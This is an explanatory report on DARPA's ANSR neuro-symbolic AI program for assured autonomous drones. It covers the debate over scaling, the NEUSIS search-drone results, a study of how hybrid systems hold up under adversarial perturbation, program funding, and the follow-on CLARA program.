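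Splitting the problem this way is sensible, but it puts off the hardest part. A proof of safe flight that assumes perfect perception does not cover the component that caused all of TaxiNet's failures in Berkeley's analysis. The second phase was therefore the real test of whether hybrid AI was easier to assure.

DARPA's baseline was a remotely piloted drone with the best machine learning of the day, which it projected would recognize 60% of objects correctly after a moderate amount of training. On a 2020 benchmark, the best systems recognized activities, such as what a group of people is doing, with an accuracy of 30–40% or less. The program aimed for an order-of-magnitude improvement over then-current baselines. Accuracy cannot rise tenfold from 60%, so the natural reading is a tenfold cut in errors, from 40% to 4%, although the solicitation does not state this explicitly.

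The other main target was for performance to fall by less than 5% when the red team changed a scene from those in training, for instance by altering the kinds of people and vehicles in it or how they moved. TaxiNet, which did far worse in dark pictures than in bright ones, would have missed this target by a wide margin. The target is easy to meet on its own, because a system that is wrong half the time in every scene loses nothing when the scene changes. Its difficulty also depends on how hard the red team tries. Neema had offered his 2017 targets as an illustration, but DARPA warned that it could use the ANSR metrics to decide whether to continue funding.

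### The argument against scale

Companies were building AI models with hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, because larger models trained on more data kept getting better. DARPA called this trend "not sustainable", given the computing power and data it consumed, and said it did not meet military needs. Defense systems often have little training data and no link to a large data center, and they must work in unfamiliar places and leave a record that people can audit.

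The first of these claims has held up poorly, since scaling has carried AI much further than the solicitation would have led one to expect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that let it keep its earlier reasoning from turn to turn. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in an adapted setup. Prices have also fallen. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. That is the cost of using a model rather than training one,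 and growth might still hit a limit.

The way Astra won doesn't fully support either side. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for neuro-symbolic AI for years, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". But Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also said that outsiders didn't know how robust the ability was or much about how the system worked. Symbols do seem to help, as DARPA expected, but a general-purpose model produced them itself, apparently without experts supplying the rules of each game. A model's notes still differ from a verified program in a way that is important for assurance, because the proof of a program that controls a drone covers what the drone will do, while nothing guarantees that a model will follow its notes.

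Large models also remain unreliable at some very easy tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these rates probably overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. They are still a concern for a machine that has to judge thousands of video frames.

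Counting is a particular weakness. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra among other models, accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as the models' overall scores rose. Bigger models may fix much of this. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted curves to the errors of five series of vision-language models and extended them to unlimited size and visual detail. The projected error shrank to almost nothing in 72% of the perception cases, but in 20% it leveled off with at least a fifth of the questions answered wrong.

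DARPA's narrower claim about machines short of data and computing power holds up better. A drone can't count on a connection to the data center that runs Astra. But small systems have improved quickly. ARC Prize's 2026 contest required entries that could run offline, and Faisal reports that the winner scored 91.25% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

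There is also some direct evidence that mixing the two kinds of AI helps when computing power is scarce. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the contest in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the leaderboard, higher than either part alone but far below the 2026 winner.

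Velasquez and his co-authors, including Neema, gave the fullest later defense of DARPA's position. They noted that a human brain uses about 3.15 megawatt-hours in its first 18 years, while training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. They also answered the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power always eventually beat built-in human knowledge. Their counterexample was AlphaStar, a program that plays the game StarCraft and did much worse without first training on 987,000 recordings of skilled human players. This reply is weak because recordings are training data rather than symbolic rules. Their doubts about whether large models can reason also rest on studies from 2023 and 2024, and Kelly and colleagues list computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow among what AI has done since.

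Velasquez and colleagues conclude that their approach is "complementary" to scaling, despite the word "antithesis" in their title. Their best evidence comes from off-road driving. One system with the conservation laws of physics built in matched the best existing method at predicting a vehicle's motion, using 1% of the training data and 96.9% fewer parameters. Small military vehicles need reductions of this kind. But the system relied on laws that physicists worked out long ago, and nobody has a comparable equation for telling a fighter from a bystander.

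## 2023–2026: ANSR's teams and results after Neema left

Neema left DARPA in September 2022, about three months after the agency asked for ANSR proposals and before it announced any teams. Alvaro Velasquez had taken over by mid-November. DARPA's *The model (and simulation) researcher* (2022), the page for a podcast interview with him, describes him as "inheriting management" of ANSR. Velasquez had overseen machine intelligence work in part of the Air Force Research Laboratory. He and Neema later co-wrote the 2025 paper that defended hybrid AI against the case for ever larger networks.

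Velasquez was still in charge when DARPA announced the teams in September 2023. The University of Colorado Boulder's undated staff page, *Alvaro Velasquez*, describes him as an assistant professor who leads DARPA programs on neuro-symbolic AI and autonomy. It does not name ANSR, and DARPA does not appear to have announced a later manager, so it is unclear who runs the program now.

### The teams

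DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists eight institutions that would develop hybrid algorithms. Four would do only that: the University of California, Los Angeles, the University of Central Florida, Carnegie Mellon University and Monash University in Australia. Vanderbilt, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the research institute SRI International would also work on assurance. The company Systems & Technology Research (STR) would supply the test missions, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory would evaluate everyone's work.

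Every assurance team was therefore also building the kind of algorithm it had to assure. This lets a team design its algorithm to be easy to analyze, but it also makes the outside evaluator more important.

Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins had all worked on Assured Autonomy too. Vanderbilt is Neema's own university, and DARPA does not appear to have published how it handled this connection in either program. DARPA announced the ANSR teams a year after he left, without saying who chose them. Nothing in the public record suggests that the choice of Vanderbilt was improper, and Vanderbilt, like Berkeley and Collins, had relevant experience.

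### A simulated neighborhood

STR and Microsoft built HAMERITT, the environment in which the teams trained and tested their software. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy*, by Keno, Pioch and colleagues (2024), describes it. HAMERITT gives the drone's software the usual camera pictures and depth measurements, along with a file of symbolic information about the mission.

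For example, the file might describe the target as a car with a white garage to its right, and give the probability that the car is in each quarter of the search area. It might also list a street as closed to the drone for the few minutes when the target will be driving along it. The software then has to combine the two kinds of information. If two identical blue cars come into view, the software can identify the target only by using the description of its surroundings.

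For the program's first evaluation, HAMERITT generated more than 9,000 variations of search missions in a suburban neighborhood, which differed in the drone's route and height, the weather, the foliage and the camera noise. As DARPA had planned, the evaluation tested scene interpretation and route planning separately. The software that interpreted the scene was given a prepared flight path that was certain to pass the target, while the software that chose the route received the target's true position from the simulator as soon as a camera pointed at it.

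### Monash's search drone

The Monash researchers tested perception and flight together. With ANSR funding, Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (*NEUSIS*, 2024) built a drone system that searches for particular cars in HAMERITT's neighborhood. The drone has five minutes to search parts of an area 500 meters square for targets such as "a red SUV". Some missions include decoys, such as a car of the right type and color parked outside the search areas.

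NEUSIS has three parts. In the first, a large language model writes a short program that calls ready-made vision networks, which find the cars, trace their outlines and identify their type and color. A depth camera then gives each car's 3D position.

The second part is a "world model", a map of the neighborhood that also holds the system's current estimates of where the targets are. It discards detections that break physical rules, such as a car high above the ground or inside a wall. It also merges repeated sightings of a car, accounting for the uncertainty of each, and reports the car only when its confidence passes a threshold.

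The third part plans the flight. A solver sets the order of the search areas and the time to spend in each, based on their size, their distance and the chance that they contain a target. A standard route-finding algorithm then plots a path around obstacles and forbidden zones. None of these parts uses learning to choose the route, so an engineer can inspect the rules behind it.

The researchers compared NEUSIS with a baseline that combined YOLO-World, a network that finds objects from a written description, with Fields2Cover, a planner designed for farm vehicles. The researchers say both components were originally selected for the ANSR program. A target counted as found if the system reported it within 5 meters of its true position. Missed targets and false reports both lower the F1 score, which is out of 100.

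| System | Targets found | F1 score of final reports |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29.6% | 4.4 |
| Baseline with Monash's planner | 31.7% | 6.2 |
| Baseline with Monash's vision software | 36.2% | 24.4 |
| Monash's planner and vision software | 40.3% | 41.3 |
| Full NEUSIS, with the world model | 61.8% | 52.1 |

The baseline's 29.6% overstates its performance, because it made false reports across the map and needed only one report to be right. The biggest gain in targets found came in the last row, when the researchers added the world model and a tracker that follows each car between frames. Using only its basic reasoning, without merging repeated sightings, the world model found 59.8%. Simple rules about possible car locations seem to have helped a lot, as DARPA had predicted, but they barely helped when the farm planner was flying the drone. Monash's planner let the system see cars from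 more directions, which gave the world model better observations.

NEUSIS still missed 38% of the targets, and about 40% of its final reports were wrong. The share of missed targets fell by a little under half, while ANSR's goal was a roughly tenfold improvement, though the two measures differ. Some misses were unavoidable because the five-minute limit was too short to cover every search area. In a separate test, the simulator reported any target within 25 meters of the drone, which ruled out vision errors, but the drone still found only 54.5% of the targets.

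The researchers tested the drone only in simulation, and they gave it accurate positions and a correct map of every wall and tree, which it would not have in a real city. They measured how well the drone searched rather than how safely it flew. They did not report how often it entered a forbidden zone or prove that it would stay out.

NEUSIS also integrates its rules and neural networks less closely than the design DARPA outlined in 2022. The rules correct the networks' mistakes during a flight but aren't used in training the networks.

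### Does adding symbols make a system more robust?

Measured results from ANSR's assurance teams are hard to find. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* puts the institute's share of the funding at $5.4 million. It describes the TrinityNS framework, which combines large general-purpose models with logic programming, but gives no test results.

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), working outside the program, tested ANSR's main idea in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. They compared hybrid systems with ordinary neural networks on six tasks, from adding digits to recognizing speech. Most of the researchers worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which paid for the study from its internal research program.

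They built the hybrids with Scallop, software that lets a network and a logic program train together. Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits. The network looks at each picture and gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The program then calculates the probability of each possible sum *s*:

$$\Pr(s)=\sum_{a+b=s}p_1(a)\,p_2(b)$$

Here *p*₁(*a*) is the network's probability that the first picture shows the digit *a*, and *p*₂(*b*) is its probability that the second shows *b*. If the program gives the correct sum a low probability, training adjusts the network. The individual pictures don't need labels, because the rule for addition and the correct total provide enough information. To save time, Scallop keeps only the *k* most likely combinations of digits.

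The ordinary networks had the same image or sound layers but also had to learn the rule. The researchers then attacked both kinds of system with small changes to the input, calculated with full knowledge of how the system worked. The table gives the results for *k* = 3, and its last two columns show how much of its original accuracy each system lost.

| Task | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, hybrid | Lost under attack, network | Lost under attack, hybrid |
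|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Add 5 digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| Count the 3s and 4s in 5 pictures | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| Recognize animals and vehicles | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Trace connections between dots | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% |
| Recognize spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% |

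The strength of the attacks varied between tasks, so results can't be compared across rows. The hybrid was clearly more robust than the network only at arithmetic and counting. Counting gives the fairest comparison, because both systems did well at it before the attack. When the pictures had ordinary damage such as blur or fog, the hybrid lost 14.5% of its accuracy at counting, and the network lost 27.8%.

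Rules helped less when they described the world loosely. To recognize animals and vehicles, the hybrid's network judged 11 features, such as "has wings" and "has hooves", and the program worked out the answer from them. It defined a cat, for instance, as a mammal with retractable claws. But a picture may not show a cat's claws or an airplane's wheels, and the hybrid was less accurate than a network that identified the animal or vehicle directly.

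The worst result for hybrids came from tracing connections between dots. The network was supposed to mark the dots and which neighboring points were joined, so that the program could follow the path. When the researchers plotted these marks, they found that the marks did not correspond to the real dots and lines. The network had learned to control the program's answer by switching a single imaginary dot on or off in a region that stayed the same for every picture. The hybrid was about as accurate as the ordinary network, but it lost almost all of its accuracy under attack.

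This is a serious problem for the kind of proof ANSR wanted. An engineer could validly prove that the program follows paths correctly, even if the paths were unrelated to the picture. But the researchers could see the fault by plotting the hybrid's intermediate results. With an ordinary network, they could not have made such a plot, and the accuracy score would not have revealed the fault.

The study also found only partial support for DARPA's hope that hybrids would need less training data. With 5% of the data, the hybrid added three digits correctly 91.7% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the network. With 5% of the animal and vehicle pictures, the network did better, by 41.1% to 30.1%. Richards and colleagues used small academic datasets and one software library, so a carefully engineered hybrid might do better. But their results suggest that symbols help most when people already know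 the exact rule, as they do for staying out of a zone but not for recognizing a hostile fighter.

### Funding and the missing live exercise

ANSR received $9.62 million in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024 and $19 million in 2025, according to Vincent Carchidi's Forecast International article *Intelligent Partnership in War*, which cites DARPA's June 2025 budget book. The budget book's estimate for 2026 was $4 million. Carchidi attributes the drop to an accounting change and, probably, to the program nearing completion.

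The drop is still surprising given the schedule. If the 48-month plan began around when DARPA announced the teams, the final phase would run from about June 2026 to September 2027. The $4 million would then have to cover much of the work on complete simulated missions and the start of the live exercises, unless money was left over from earlier years. The figure would be easier to explain if the plan began earlier.

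The program was supposed to end with a fully autonomous reconnaissance mission at a military site. In 2024 Keno and colleagues still listed field tests as future work, along with a denser city and missions in which the drone would follow or avoid moving vehicles. As of December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have reported a live exercise or published the results of any ANSR evaluation, so outsiders cannot check whether the teams met its targets.

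### CLARA and a different idea of assurance

In February 2026 DARPA asked for proposals for Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), another program that combines machine learning with explicit reasoning. Its aims overlap with ANSR's, but the program page, DARPA's *CLARA*, does not mention ANSR. CLARA belongs to a different office and is not built around a drone. Its possible uses include supply chains, wargames, medicine and law.

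DARPA complains that companies usually "tack" reasoning software onto a large language model, which gives only weak assurance. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that in such systems, the learned model often sends requests to a separate reasoning program. CLARA instead requires the model to use reasoning both when it learns and when it produces answers. NEUSIS would probably not qualify, but the Scallop hybrids come close to what DARPA wants, so CLARA's teams will have to watch for networks that learn to feed false symbols to a sound program.

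In an information session, the program manager, Benjamin Grosof, asked for systems whose answers software can fully verify, with error rates no higher than those of the best existing systems (Grosof, 2026, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*). In the first 15 months, each team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning. In the next nine months, it must add a second kind of learning and show that its system needs less training data than existing ones. Each team can receive up to $2 million.

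Computing time also has to stay manageable as knowledge grows, which is difficult when the software reasons about probabilities. A complete table of probabilities for 600 true-or-false statements needs 2^600 entries, a number with 181 digits. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 small tables are enough, with 60 × 2^10 = 61,440 entries in total. This reduction depends on finding groups that really are independent, which DARPA expects to be one of the program's technical challenges.

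Grosof defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability". The software should attach to each conclusion a proof that a specialist with no training in logic can follow. His example is a pilot system that checked whether banks complied with a Federal Reserve regulation. He estimates that it was about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms.

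ANSR's definition was broader, because it included how a whole machine behaves in its surroundings and required a risk estimate for anything the proofs did not cover. CLARA's proofs show that a conclusion follows from the facts and rules the software was given. They suit banking, where people have already written the rules and recorded most of the facts. They are less reassuring for another of Grosof's examples, a system that selects military targets and has a rule against striking too close to a school bus. A proof could show that the system applied the rule, but the bus would still be in danger if the sensors had missed it. CLARA will measure reliability separately, by comparing the teams' systems with traditionally built ones.

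One prospective applicant asked how assurance would work when the facts are uncertain, and how likely it would have to be that terrorists were using a school before a strike could put a school bus at risk. DARPA did not suggest a threshold but replied that CLARA would focus on conclusions that include probabilities and information about how far to trust them, such as upper and lower bounds.
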